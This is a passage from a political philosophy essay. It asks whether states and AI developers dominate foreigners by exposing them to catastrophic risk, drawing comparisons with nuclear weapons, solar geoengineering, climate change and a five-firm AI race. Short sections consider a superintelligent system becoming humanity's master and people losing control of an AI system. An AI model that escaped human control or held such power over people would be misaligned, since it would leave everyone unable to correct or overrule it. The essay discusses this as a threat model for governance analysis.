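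A direct account would also cover people whose own government doesn't represent them. *The Domination of States* (2016) criticises Pettit for holding that only representative states have a valid claim against being dominated from outside. If B were a dictatorship, its people would have no such claim through their state on Pettit's view, even though F would endanger them just as much.

Sandven (2021), in *The Legitimacy of Border Control*, takes the direct view of migration, arguing that wealthy states dominate vulnerable individuals abroad by exercising arbitrary power over them. Pettit is more cautious. In a note to his 2026 paper, he says that a state which refuses people entry doesn't straightforwardly dominate them, because it doesn't interfere with them in the way it does when it imposes law. He might say the same about F's permit, which imposes no law on anyone in B. But the permit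 seems closer to interference than a closed border does, because it exposes people to a new danger rather than withholding something from them.

However this is resolved, the account fits children badly. Pettit's theory is about how adults should treat one another, but roughly a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that exposing a baby to danger must usually be wrong for some other reason, such as a failure of care. So even if A dominates every adult in B, domination isn't the only thing wrong with the permit, and it may not be the worst.

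### Does a dominated person have a claim to vote?

Domination doesn't always give people a claim to a vote. Pettit thinks a mugger dominates his victim, though he notes that the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke reads the tradition differently. Even if Pettit is right, the victim needs the police rather than a vote on whether the mugger robs her.

Pettit distinguishes private domination, by fellow citizens or businesses, from public domination, by one's own state. The remedy for private domination is mainly protective law. A worker whose boss can fire her for her opinions needs a rule against such firings, and whether she should also have a seat on the board is a separate question. The remedy for public domination is for citizens to control the state together, through elections and *contestation*, an effective power to challenge a decision and have it reviewed.

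A's power over B doesn't fit either category neatly. A is a state, but it doesn't govern B as a colonial power would. It is more like a powerful neighbour whom nobody has restrained. This suggests the remedy should be an international order strong enough to bind A, in which the people of B take part through their own state, rather than a vote in A's elections. Maheshwari and Nyholm do suggest giving people who bear a risk a role in deciding about it, but they don't say what form that role should take, and a right to object might be enough.

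Kolodny's own theory gives the people of B even less. He thinks people mainly object to *subordination*, which means ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks it arises only between individual people in genuine relationships, and only when someone involved is aware of the power. Citizens can be subordinate to officials, since in Kolodny's phrase the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". But a farmer in B who has never heard of F isn't anybody's inferior in this sense. It is hard to believe that she has no complaint against F until she hears of it. Pettit's theory handles her case better, because it allows that people can be dominated without knowing it.

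### The AI system as master

Some philosophers apply republican theory to the AI system itself. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. A republican thinks even that outcome would be a disaster, because a system far more capable than any human could be entirely friendly and still be able to interfere in people's lives at will. Like a kind master, it would leave people unfree however well it treated them.

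This complaint differs from the one against A and F because the developer already has its power, whereas the system's power might only come to exist later. In Pettit's terms, a machine doesn't yet dominate the people of B, though they have reason to worry about that in proportion to how likely it is. Not every catastrophe would involve domination by the system, either. A program that killed everyone through a malfunction, unaware of what it was doing, would lack the kind of will that Pettit requires of a dominator.

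The people the system might dominate are also different. If people lost control of it, A's voters and F's own managers would be in the same position as everyone in B. A worldwide vote before the training run could end A's power to decide alone, but a yes vote might still lead to a machine that nobody could overrule.

Preventing domination by an AI system could make domination by F worse. Suppose F builds a very powerful system that always obeys F. The system doesn't dominate anyone, because it has no will of its own to impose. But F could use it against anyone F chose, which F can't do with the 1% risk of an accident. The farmer in B would then have a reason to flatter F's director.

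## When does severe, unavoidable exposure count as being ruled?

If an accident with F's system killed everyone, nothing people in B had said or done beforehand would have made any difference. They can't move out of range, build a shelter or earn an exemption by good behaviour. One might think this gives A more power over them than an ordinary government has, since people can usually avoid a government's punishment by obeying it. On this view, a decision that merely affects people becomes a way of ruling them once its effects are severe enough and hard enough to avoid.

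It isn't obvious what would turn exposure into rule. The people of B cannot escape the risk or protect themselves, the damage would be irreversible, the stakes are enormous, and A could end B's capacity to govern itself. These features all matter politically, but they also occur in cases where nobody seems to rule anyone.

### Five possible thresholds

The lack of an easy exit helps explain why residents have a stronger claim to a vote than tourists do. But being unable to escape something is neither sufficient nor necessary for being ruled by it. Nobody can escape an asteroid, yet it doesn't rule anyone. That may be only because an asteroid isn't an agent, so suppose a chemical firm learns to make perfect vanilla for almost nothing, knowing that this will ruin the vanilla growers of Madagascar. The growers can't avoid the shock, but the firm doesn't govern Madagascar. People can also be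 ruled when exit is easy. A Luxembourger can move to Belgium with little trouble, but Luxembourg still governs her until she does.

Valentini writes in *Who Should Decide?* that in 2016, as an Italian living in Britain, she could vote in neither the Brexit referendum nor the American presidential election. She could escape Brexit by moving back to the Continent, as she later did, but she doubted that anyone could escape Donald Trump's presidency. She also thought the American decision mattered more. Yet her exclusion from the referendum troubled her considerably more. She suggests this was because Britain could easily have included people like her and was changing the terms on which they had moved there. Her example counts against treating high stakes and the lack of an escape as sufficient for a claim to vote. It is slight evidence, since it rests on one person's feelings, and perhaps people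 just don't resent exclusions that seem impossible to remedy.

People who can't leave may still be able to protect themselves. Maheshwari and Nyholm quote an example from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, in which someone who fears attack on the street always travels by taxi. She can pay for safety, but the people of B can't buy safety from F at any price. They would be equally helpless if a laboratory in A accidentally released a deadly flu for which nobody had a vaccine. The laboratory might have been terribly careless, but it wouldn't be governing anyone. If A had a vaccine and B didn't, A would look more like a ruler, even though the flu would be no worse, because A could demand something in return for sharing the vaccine.

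*Irreversibility* removes a normal remedy for bad government, which is to win the next vote and repeal the decision. Van Buuren points out in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that many democracies have recovered from foreign occupation, whereas mass death in a nuclear war would end all prospect of recovery. But many irreversible acts have nothing to do with government. Sailors and the animals they brought to Mauritius wiped out the dodo in the seventeenth century. No one since has been able to undo that, but the sailors don't rule us. Irreversible destruction is also unlike government in one respect, because a ruler normally expects to go on having subjects.

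If severe exposure counts as being ruled because the stakes are so large, it is hard to say whose stakes matter. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian does not govern her, even though she loses everything. Dying along with everyone she cares about may be worse for her than dying alone, but it is unclear why the other deaths would make her killer her ruler. If the total number of victims matters instead, there must be some number at which endangering people becomes governing them, and any particular number seems arbitrary.

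The power to end a people's capacity to govern itself is a better candidate for rule, because losing that capacity is a political loss and not just a very large personal one, but it still isn't enough. Van Buuren thinks the fundamental problem with nuclear weapons in a democracy is that they allow someone to destroy the democracy permanently. A clumsy technician might do the same to Iceland by dropping a flask of a sufficiently deadly virus, yet he doesn't rule Icelanders whenever he holds it, because being able to destroy their democracy isn't the same as directing it.

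A defender can say that these features matter only in combination, and only if somebody knowingly brings them about. The asteroid has all five, but nobody sends it, and the flu and the flask are accidents. F's permit is different because A issues it knowing there is a 1% chance of disaster.

### The argument from basic terms

At its strongest, the argument that A rules the people of B might go as follows:

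1. Someone who settles the basic terms on which other people live, when they can neither leave nor refuse, rules them.
2. Whether everyone faces a serious chance of an irreversible end is one of the basic terms on which people live.
3. By knowingly permitting F's training run, A settles this for the people of B.
4. The people of B can neither leave nor refuse.
5. Therefore, A rules the people of B in this respect.

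The all-subjected principle would then give them a say over the training run. The argument doesn't give rejected suitors a say, since a rejection seldom settles the basic terms of anyone's life. It also doesn't require a law or a threat. That may be an advantage, because governments often exercise power without telling anyone what to do. When a parliament declares war or lets a company dam a river, most citizens receive no order, but the parliament is surely governing them.

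The main reply is that severity makes a wrong worse but doesn't make it a form of rule, because ruling people means directing what they do. Murder is worse than extortion, but an extortionist is more like a ruler, since he wants his victim to do something and may leave her alone if she does it. Valentini interprets subjection as either coercion or authoritative command, and in both cases the subject must do or avoid something. People can disobey a tax law or even a mugger, but it is hard to imagine how a farmer in B could disobey F's permit.

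According to this reply, the first premise is plausible only because "terms" can mean either the rules people live under or the circumstances they live in. Someone who sets the rules for people who can't leave rules them. But a chance of extinction is a circumstance, and someone can change other people's circumstances without ruling them, as the vanilla firm does. The war and the dam count as government because the same parliament also taxes and polices the citizens. A foreign parliament that declares war on them is their enemy, and it would be odd to call it their government as well.

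This seems mostly right, but directing people doesn't always require orders. Suppose one man on Earth controls the oxygen supply of a settlement on Mars. He never gives the settlers orders, but he turns the supply up or down as he pleases. They would soon start studying what pleases him, and it would be strange to say he doesn't rule them just because he never speaks. Now suppose he sets the supply by rolling dice, whatever the settlers do. They may be in even greater danger, but they can't protect themselves by learning to please him. He is then more like a natural hazard than a ruler, although they can still blame him.

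The example suggests that controlling a danger becomes a way of ruling people when the controller makes the danger depend on what they do. A single training run doesn't meet this condition, because A can't raise the risk to 2% for only the people in B who annoy it. The man on Earth could put away his dice tomorrow, and A could start making its permits depend on B's behaviour. That possibility may be enough for domination, but it would exist even if the danger were far less severe than extinction.

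### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have exposed foreigners to severe and unavoidable danger for decades. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney (2024) says the central question is which political arrangements would preserve security and liberty in the nuclear age. He divides the answers into three schools. The repair school thinks states can treat nuclear weapons much like earlier weapons and need only adjust their strategy. The reform school relies on deterrence, with arms control to make it safer. The revolution school thinks states can no longer keep their people safe and that survival requires a fundamentally different world order.

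Even the revolution school doesn't straightforwardly support the argument from basic terms. Deudney emphasises that a subset of humanity built the weapons, but he describes the system of states as close to anarchy. On his account, people are in danger because nobody governs the nuclear states, which is different from saying that those states govern everybody else. Some members of the school also reject a world state because they fear it would become a despotism that nobody could check.

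Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, comes closer to describing the danger as rule. In her book *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, she argues that weapons with which one person or a few can kill millions are monarchical by nature, according to Publishers Weekly's *Thermonuclear Monarchy*. In 1974 Richard Nixon told the press that he could pick up a telephone "and in 25 minutes 70 million people will be dead", according to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014). Scarry thinks Americans had to choose between getting rid of the weapons and getting rid of Congress and the citizens, and chose the latter.

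The subjects of this monarchy are mainly Americans, however. Scarry argues that the weapons violate social contract theory and the US Constitution, and that the country should therefore abolish them, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bomb Control*. That argument doesn't extend to a Peruvian, who never had a vote for Congress to lose. Her argument about consent does cover foreigners. As Gregory (2014) summarises it in *scarry thoughts*, nuclear weapons are like torture because the people they injure don't consent at all, whereas conventional war allows many levels of consent. But a private kidnapper can also torture someone, so the absence of consent doesn't show that anyone is governing. Business Standard's *Absolute power*, a critical review, calls her argument about consent "legally interesting but highly abstract".

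Van Buuren describes more concretely what citizens have lost. A conventional war needs soldiers and factory workers, so citizens who oppose it can dodge the draft or disrupt production. They lose this control in a nuclear war, which needs only a few people and may be over before anyone else can object. But this too is mainly a loss for citizens of the attacking state. People in the target country never had this control, since the attacker wasn't relying on them to fight.

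Van Buuren also argues explicitly that nuclear deterrence threatens everyone on Earth with force, including foreigners, so leaving it to voters in nine states violates both the all-subjected and all-affected principles. In effect, she says, "the global population lives in a regime of oligarchy". One of her examples is an American policy that allows nuclear use against states in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives Washington power over other countries' choices about nuclear energy. She thinks such threats coerce ordinary people and not just their governments, because the weapons hold whole populations hostage. She thinks this is true even of people who live under dictatorships, because one threat doesn't cancel another. A teenager, for example, may fear both his parents and the police if he shoplifts.

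Where a nuclear state does make such a threat, van Buuren has a good case, and the Mars example supports it. But she doesn't show that the threats reach everybody. Latin America is a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and the five nuclear states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have promised, with some reservations, not to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. A farmer in Uruguay might still starve after a nuclear war elsewhere, because smoke could block sunlight and ruin harvests. The weapons put her in severe danger, but it is hard to see what any of those states is using them to make her do.

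During the Cold War, the British were in greater danger from Soviet missiles than the East Germans were, but the East Germans were much more clearly under Soviet rule. Van Buuren cites a 1954 estimate that ten thermonuclear warheads of 10 megatons each could effectively destroy the United Kingdom. The Soviet Union came to have far more destructive power than that, so it could have ended British self-government in an afternoon. It had much less reason to bomb its ally East Germany. But Moscow had installed East Germany's government, and Soviet tanks put down a workers' uprising there in 1953.

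People can accept this and still want shared control of the weapons. Deudney's *Bounding Power* proposes moving control to the global level, for instance by giving a global agency part of the launch codes, as Luis Cabrera notes in an interview with him. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* contrasts this mutual restraint with the view that only an authoritative world state can solve the problem. An agency with part of the codes could make the Uruguayan farmer safer whether or not the nuclear states had been ruling her.

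### Solar geoengineering

Solar radiation management means cooling the planet by reflecting more sunlight into space. The most discussed method is to spray tiny sulfate particles into the upper atmosphere. It might work within months and cost little enough for a medium-sized country to pay for it alone. It might also disrupt rainfall, especially in Africa and Asia. If the spraying stopped suddenly while greenhouse gas levels were still high, temperatures would rise very quickly, which researchers call *termination shock*. Floyd (2023) writes in *Solar Geoengineering* that one actor or a small coalition is increasingly likely to use solar radiation management.

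The philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith connects geoengineering with domination, which he defines, much as Pettit does, as the arbitrary exercise of superior power. In *Who May Geoengineer* (2021), he imagines an island state called Oceania that is about to disappear under the rising sea and sprays particles to save itself. He denies that this is ordinary self-defence, because it redirects the danger onto innocent people elsewhere. It is like tricking a gangster who wants to kill you into attacking somebody else.

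Smith thinks the spraying might instead be a justified revolution against high-emitting states, which in his view already dominate low-emitting ones. But he thinks it would be justified only if it actually made relations between states less dominating, however good Oceania's intentions or odds of success. Oceania must also let the people who may suffer from the spraying, or their representatives, take part in decisions about it. Being a democracy isn't enough, because the potential victims live elsewhere.

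So Smith would give endangered foreigners a say even if Oceania makes no law for them. His reason is that revolutionaries who claim to speak for the oppressed have to include them, not that the danger is severe. We can't infer from this what a rich country would owe foreigners if it sprayed for its own benefit and claimed to represent nobody else.

The technology itself may provide a reason, because whoever runs the spraying must keep deciding how much to spray and where, and these choices affect who gets rain. In a later brief, *Who May Geoengineer II*, Smith expects powerful actors to choose injection sites that reduce their own risks over sites that are best for others. A government that depends on the operator for its rainfall may hesitate to vote against the operator at the United Nations. The operator is therefore much more like the man with the oxygen supply than A is, even though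 the people it endangers will probably survive.

An operator could also use termination shock as a threat. Smith hopes low-emitting countries would do this, because high emitters would then have to cut emissions or risk an end to the spraying. He compares this to mutually assured destruction. But the shock would also hit poor countries that had no part in the decision, so Oceania might come to dominate people as innocent as its own. Smith's answer would presumably be to include them. His later brief shows how hard that might be, because the countries with the best claim to use the technology, such as the Marshall Islands, are among the least able to deploy it. If they delegated the job to the European Union or SpaceX, they might not keep what he calls "substantive control".

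Irreversibility works differently here than with F's system. Smith mentions his earlier argument that spraying without cutting emissions would contribute to a dominating relationship between the present and the future. People born later would have to keep the spraying going or suffer the shock. That is a way of directing what they do, whereas extinction would leave no later people to direct.

Even this much control doesn't clearly entitle foreigners to a share in the operator's government. An upstream state may decide every year how much river water reaches farmers in the next country, and the usual remedy is a treaty about the water rather than a vote in the upstream state's elections. But a share in decisions about the river would be enough to protect the farmers, and Smith asks only for a similar share in decisions about the spraying.

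### How likely must the disaster be?

Being under a government's rule doesn't normally depend on probability. A speed limit applies to a driver on an empty road even if the police almost certainly won't catch her. The argument from basic terms is different, because its second premise requires a *serious* chance of disaster.

About 40,000 of 340 million Americans die on the roads each year, or roughly 1 in 8,500. For scale, the table compares this with three possible risks from F's system, assuming that repeated runs are independent and that 8.2 billion people are alive.

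| Chance that a run kills everyone | Expected deaths | Equivalent time exposed to American road risk | Number of runs that makes a disaster more likely than not |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One in a million | 8,200 | 3 days | about 693,000 |
| 1% | 82 million | 85 years | 69 |
| 10% | 820 million | 850 years | 7 |

A one-in-a-million risk, equal to three days of road danger, can hardly be one of the basic terms of anyone's life. At 1%, a single run imposes about a lifetime of road danger at once, and at 10% people could reasonably rethink most of their plans. So if the argument works at all, it probably needs a risk much closer to 1% than to one in a million. The 8,200 expected deaths from the smaller risk may still be a serious objection to the run, even if no individual has much to fear.

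The comparison with roads also favors A, because drivers accept some danger in return for being able to drive. Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss a proposal by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that imposing a risk on someone is acceptable only if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The people of B might accept a one-in-a-million risk on those terms if F's system brought them better medicine. At 10%, it is hard to think of a large enough benefit. But the benefit bears on whether A may impose the risk, not on whether A rules the people of B, since a government can rule people to their great advantage.

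With a minimum probability, a government could lose subjects by becoming less dangerous to them, which is odd because governments don't normally lose subjects that way. Suppose F's engineers find a safer method, and the risk falls from 1% to one in a million. The same office in A issues the same permit, and people in B still have no say, but they are no longer A's subjects.

A defender might reply that whether A rules the people of B depends on the largest risk A *could* permit, not the one it does permit. A could allow a 10% risk next year, so it would rule them even while F's system was safe. But this reply has the same problem as Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, since A would rule them even if it had banned such systems.

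If the actual probability matters after all, somebody has to estimate it. A's experts may put the risk at one in a million while B's put it at 10%. The people of B would be subjects with a vote on the second estimate, but not on the first. The size of the risk is probably also what they would most want to argue about if they had a vote. So someone would have to settle the question the demos was supposed to discuss before anyone could decide who belongs in the demos.

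## Do high-emitting states dominate the countries that climate change endangers?

The sea is already rising around low-lying islands, so we can see that climate change endangers them without settling a disputed probability. Philosophers have also developed the charge of domination more fully for climate change than for any other cross-border danger.

Some of this work is about relations between generations rather than between states. In *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, Gardiner (2013) describes an *intergenerational storm*, in which each generation can take modest benefits for itself and leave very heavy burdens to all later ones. Smith, who defends revolutionary geoengineering, borrowed the phrase for a 2013 article, *The Intergenerational Storm*, whose subtitle asks whether the problem is a dilemma or domination. *Climate crisis, intergenerational domination and representation of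 future generations* (Ojanen 2019) argues that it is domination, because living people can arbitrarily determine the conditions in which later people will act, and later people have no recourse against them. In Ojanen's view, the domination comes from living people's freedom to use this power arbitrarily, rather than from the power itself. Living people can't stop affecting posterity, but they could accept limits on how they do it.

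Unlike future generations, island states exist now and can negotiate, protest and sue. If high emitters dominate them, it must be because these activities don't give the islands enough control.

### Why small emitters have so little leverage

Domination, as Smith understands it, requires having more power than the other party, and that power is usually social. A slave owner gets his power from the law, armed overseers and other slave owners, since he is rarely stronger than his slaves by nature.

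A country like Tuvalu, a group of Pacific atolls with about 10,000 people, has little to bargain with at a climate conference because it has hardly any emissions to cut. No agreement can work without the largest emitters, which are also less vulnerable to warming and so can tolerate a weak agreement much longer than Tuvalu can. Smith adds that these states have more money, stronger armies and higher standing in international institutions, and that no global election or climate court can meaningfully constrain them. International courts have since confirmed that states have climate duties, but those courts have little power to make a large emitter comply.

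Smith concedes that the Paris Agreement might, on optimistic assumptions, keep warming to two degrees, but he still describes it as a decision by the powerful for the weak. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026, and no island government could prevent it.

A country's share of emissions depends somewhat on what is counted. The table compares 2025 figures from the EU's EDGAR database, reported by Argus Media in September 2026, with two other counts. Rhodium Group's *Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025) gives net emissions for 2024, and Carbon Brief's *GHG emissions ‘hit record’ in 2025* (2025) gives the Global Carbon Project's shares for carbon dioxide alone.

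| Emitter | All greenhouse gases, 2025 (Argus Media) | Net greenhouse gases, 2024 (Rhodium Group) | Carbon dioxide only (Carbon Brief) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| China | 29.5% | 26% | 32% |
| United States | 11.1% | 12% | 13% |
| India | 8.3% | 8% | 8% |
| EU | 5.8% | 6% | 6% |

With Russia (4.8%) and Indonesia (2.5%) included, these economies produce 62% of the world's emissions and contain half its people. The average American emits about 2.7 times the world average, while the average Indian emits less than half of it. India's total emissions make it a high emitter for the purposes of bargaining, even though most Indians emit very little.

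Small island states together probably produce less than 1% of global emissions, which an abstract reposted by Island Innovation calls "negligible". They have slightly less than 1% of the world's people, so their small share of emissions mostly reflects their small populations. Smith's argument requires only that any cuts they could make are too small to bargain with, not that their emissions per person are especially low.

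### What island governments have claimed

Tuvalu, Nauru, Kiribati and Fiji declared when they signed the UN climate convention in 1992 that they were not giving up any rights under international law concerning other states' responsibility for climate damage. The islands later got loss and damage recognised in Article 8 of the Paris Agreement, but an accompanying decision said that the article provides no basis for liability or compensation. United Nations University's *Law-making Initiatives of Small Island Developing States on Loss and Damage* describes how island states have since also sought reparations outside the UN negotiations.

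Small island states also describe climate change as a threat to their existence. A New Statesman headline gives the view of Walton Webson, then chair of the Alliance of Small Island States, as "For us, climate change is life and death." In 2023 Tuvalu amended its constitution to say that the state will continue forever, even if it loses its physical territory. Tuvalu thereby claims a right to remain sovereign, but doesn't ask for a vote in other countries' elections.

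Tuvalu's treaty with Australia, the Falepili Union, shows how climate change can reduce a state's sovereignty before its land is gone. Australia accepts up to 280 Tuvaluans a year and promises to help Tuvalu after disasters or if another state attacks it. In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before making security or defence arrangements with any other country. Australia contributes to climate change as one of the world's largest exporters of coal and gas, and it has gained a say over Tuvalu's foreign policy partly because Tuvaluans need somewhere to go.

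However, Tuvalu wanted the treaty. *The Falepili Union, Climate Change, and Self-Determination* (Blog of the APA, 2025) points out that Tuvaluans exercise self-determination when they negotiate such arrangements. It also notes that self-determination might mean legal independence, the survival of a way of life, or governing oneself without being dominated. A people could give up some independence without being dominated if it kept enough control over the terms. Whether Tuvalu has that control depends on how easily it could refuse Australia.

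The treaty also complicates the claim that islanders cannot leave. *Seizing history* (Baldacchino 2018) criticises work on climate change that treats them as immobile, and recommends giving migration a larger place. But at 280 people a year, it would take more than 35 years for all Tuvaluans to leave, ignoring births, and Australia controls admission. Even a quick exit that protected the people would not save their territory.

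### A side effect with millions of causes

Commuters in Ohio don't intend to flood Tuvalu when they drive to work. The philosopher Dale Jamieson thinks people see most of the acts that cause climate change as just "getting on with their lives", and he worries that the environment could be destroyed with no one responsible.

Gardiner replies that people delegate many of their responsibilities to governments. If every police officer in upstate New York resigned, Albany's safety would become the job of the city, the state and then the federal government. If they all failed, citizens would have to press them to act or set up something better. Similarly, a government that licenses power stations and taxes fuel can have power over islands even though no individual commuter does. Smith adds that high emitters know what their emissions will do, even if they don't want it to happen.

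Smith accepts that a growing share of emissions comes from people escaping dire poverty, and that a rich economy might be unable to decarbonise fast enough to save an island without greatly harming its own poor. He concludes that Oceania, his imaginary sinking island, cannot call its geoengineering self-defence. But these points also limit the charge that high-emitting states dominate endangered countries, because they leave governments less discretion over emissions than a master has over whether to use his whip. Most governments could still cut emissions much faster than they do, so the charge holds for the emissions they could avoid.

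### No emitter decides alone

If the United States stopped emitting and nobody else changed, about 89% of the world's emissions would continue. If China stopped instead, about 70% would. No state can save Tuvalu by itself. This seems to distinguish a high emitter from a slave owner, who can spare his slave whenever he likes.

Gianfranco Pellegrino, another of Gardiner's critics, argues that an earlier generation has already fixed the outcome. He compares climate change to an auditorium with a flat floor. If the front row stands, everyone behind loses the view, and it makes no further difference when the second row stands. Gardiner answers that the climate doesn't work this way. Warming will probably stay below two degrees if emissions this century are low, but probably not if they are high.

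So emitters can still make things worse, and on Pettit's account someone can interfere with a choice by making an option worse without removing it. This argument fits China or the United States well, but it fits less well for a middling emitter whose contribution barely changes the sea level. It is also harder to say that the high emitters dominate as a group, as the hostile customers in Pettit's café do, because those customers would back one another up, while each large emitter would prefer the others to cut more. Theories of structural domination avoid the problem because they don't require a single agent in control.

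This objection is weaker against the argument about bargaining power. A large emitter can ruin an agreement that islands need by refusing to join, or by joining only on terms that suit it, even if it doesn't control the climate. Smith's case therefore seems stronger as a claim about who sets the terms of the response to climate change than as a claim about who causes the problem.

### Poverty and vulnerability

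Countries that emit least are often hit hardest and least equipped to cope. CORE Econ's *Climate justice* calls this pattern the emissions vulnerability paradox and illustrates it with Haiti and the United States. The Netherlands is also exposed, since much of it is below sea level, but the Dutch can afford dykes. One could infer that vulnerable countries suffer from poverty rather than from anyone's power over them, and that they need economic development.

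Many writers argue that the endangered countries' poverty has historical causes. Columbia Law School's *Reparations for Specially Affected States* (2025), on the Caribbean, treats climate vulnerability as an outcome of colonial violence. Goldson (2025) discusses legal scholars who trace the gap in emissions to unequal power between the Global North and South. Smith also blames colonialism, though he accepts that some of the difference in vulnerability is luck, since many high emitters happen to have more resilient environments. China and India are now two of the three largest emitters, but this history fits them much less well than it fits Britain or France, and India was itself a British colony.

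A more general reply is that poverty, whoever caused it, can make people easier to dominate, as with the office cleaner who couldn't afford to lose her job. Even with money, the people of an atoll may have no higher ground on which to rebuild, and Smith thinks the loss of a homeland may be impossible to compensate.

### Would calling it unjust be enough?

Someone might accept that high emitters gravely wrong the islands but see no need to call this domination. Gardiner thinks that imposing heavy burdens on later people for modest benefits is at least unfair, and may also be reckless, selfish or cruel. Milgrim, in *Geoengineering as Defensive War*, argues instead that a nation's loss of sovereignty through climate change can be understood as the result of an unjust war.

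If the high emitters saved the islands and paid for every sea wall, but only because they chose to, the islands would still have a complaint that neither description covers. Their safety would depend on the emitters' discretion, and the next election in a large country could end that protection.

Emission cuts and compensation therefore wouldn't end the domination unless someone other than the high emitters could make them keep their promises. Stilz expects that global environmental institutions will eventually have to make law in ways that go well beyond the Paris Agreement, and asks what would make it legitimate for them to impose serious penalties for breaking their rules.

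### Comparing climate change with frontier AI

Domination is easier to allege against state A than against any high emitter because *fewer agents* are involved. In the running example, A grants one permit to one firm, so it is clearly A's decision that exposes the people of B to the 1% risk. Real AI development is somewhat more like climate change, since it involves several firms and at least two powerful states, but far fewer people would have to agree to stop it than to stop climate change.

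*Foreseeability*, by contrast, makes the charge of domination stronger for climate change than for AI. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and no large emitter can plausibly claim not to know the results, but experts still disagree widely about whether AI could escape human control. Pettit thinks an agent must know about its power in order to dominate, so a real government that sincerely doubted the danger from AI would have a better defence than a high emitter.

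Harm from climate change is also much more certain, whereas F's system has a 99% chance of killing nobody. For a republican, the low probability of harm doesn't rule out domination by A, but more certain harm gives powerful states more leverage. Tuvalu gave Australia a say over its security arrangements because it expects to need help. B's government would probably concede less to avoid a 1% risk.

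The comparison is less one-sided on *reversibility*. Lost land may never come back, and damage to the climate may be irreversible, according to E-International Relations. But warming is gradual, so islanders can challenge emitters every year and may win some concessions before the worst happens. The people of B could not challenge A's decision after an extinction. That gives them a stronger claim to contest it beforehand, but it doesn't show that A dominates them more. Tuvaluans may have to live under other states' power for generations, and in that respect their situation is closer to a slave's.

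Finally, nobody can simply stop the emissions that cause climate change. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) reports a projected fall of only 0.4% in fossil carbon dioxide emissions for 2026, despite a rapid expansion of solar and wind power and an energy shock from the conflict involving Iran. Even if new emissions stopped, past ones would go on affecting the climate. But A can refuse F's permit tomorrow without leaving anyone short of food or heating. Before the training run, A's power is therefore much closer to power at will than a high emitter's is. If people later lost control of F's system, A could no longer stop it either, and the people of B would be in far more danger, though no longer at A's mercy.

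## Can people be dominated when no single developer controls the danger?

In the running example, state A can remove the danger by refusing one firm a permit. But real developers often say that several companies are racing, and that if one slowed down alone, the others would overtake it and nobody would be safer. If this is true of every developer, perhaps none of them has power over whether the people of state B live or die.

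### Five developers

Suppose five developers each train a system with an independent 2% chance of killing everyone. The chance that all five systems turn out safe is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the total chance of catastrophe is about 9.6%. If one developer withdraws, the total falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. But if an equally dangerous newcomer takes its place, the total returns to about 9.6%.

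The table adds two other cases and gives the expected deaths among 8.2 billion people.

| What the developers do | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---:|---:|
| All five continue | 9.6% | 788 million |
| One withdraws and nobody replaces it | 7.8% | 637 million |
| One withdraws and a newcomer with a 2% risk replaces it | 9.6% | 788 million |
| One withdraws and a newcomer with a 4% risk replaces it | 11.5% | 939 million |
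| All five take more time and cut their risks to 0.5% each | 2.5% | 203 million |

A withdrawal without a replacement prevents about 151 million expected deaths, more than A would prevent by refusing F's permit. Even with a 50% chance of an equally dangerous replacement, withdrawing would prevent about 76 million, nearly as many as refusing F's permit would. So a developer who calls withdrawing pointless has to think that a replacement is almost certain or that it would be more dangerous. If the replacement would carry a 4% risk, withdrawing increases expected deaths once the chance of replacement exceeds 50%.

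The replacement needn't be a new company. The developer's staff and customers might move to the other four, which could then build more dangerous systems sooner. The result also depends on the assumption of independence. If all five systems shared one hidden flaw and could only fail together, the total chance would be 2%, and one withdrawal wouldn't reduce it.

### Five masters or none

Pettit and Frank Lovett, another republican philosopher, think that domination requires a dominator. In Lovett's words, "to be dominated is to have a master" (*Domination*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). The master can be a group, but only if its members can act together.

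On this view, each of the five developers may dominate the people of B separately, because each can expose them to twice the risk that F does. Competition often protects people from this sort of power. For example, a worker who can easily find another job has less to fear from her boss. But the people of B can't choose which developer endangers them, and they bear all five risks at once.

A developer that can't end the danger can still have power over people, even if somebody else would endanger them just as much in its absence, because it decides how carefully to train its own system. A slave owner is in a similar position if patrols would seize any slave he freed and sell him to someone else. The owner can't make his slave free, but he still dominates him because he decides whether to whip him.

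In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. If he is right, competition alone doesn't determine a developer's 2% risk.

Still, domination by individual developers can't explain the whole danger. Suppose that without rivals each developer would spend another year on safety and reduce its risk to 0.5%. The total risk would then be 2.5%, so the race accounts for about 7 of the 9.6 percentage points. A developer that took the extra year alone would reduce the total only to 8.2%, and might be overtaken by a less careful one.

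Perhaps the five developers dominate people as a group, as the hostile customers in Pettit's café do. Lovett calls such a group a *latent team*, meaning its members have solved their coordination problem or are about to. The developers don't fit this description well. They can endanger the people of B without coordinating, but they would have to coordinate to stop. If they can't do that, they aren't a team with control over the race, although each still controls its own part in it.

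### Domination without a dominator

Some philosophers think people can be dominated without a master, through social rules and incentives that no single agent controls. This *structural domination* would explain why the people of B have a complaint about the AI race itself as well as about the developers in it.

Much of this work goes back to the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. She describes Sandy, a single mother who must leave her flat when a new owner converts the building and can't find another she can afford near her work. Everyone Sandy deals with may act legally and even kindly. Young calls such cases structural injustice, which she thinks occurs when social processes put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving others power or wealth. But people under a *threat* of domination may not yet have a dominator, so Young's view needn't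 conflict with Pettit's.

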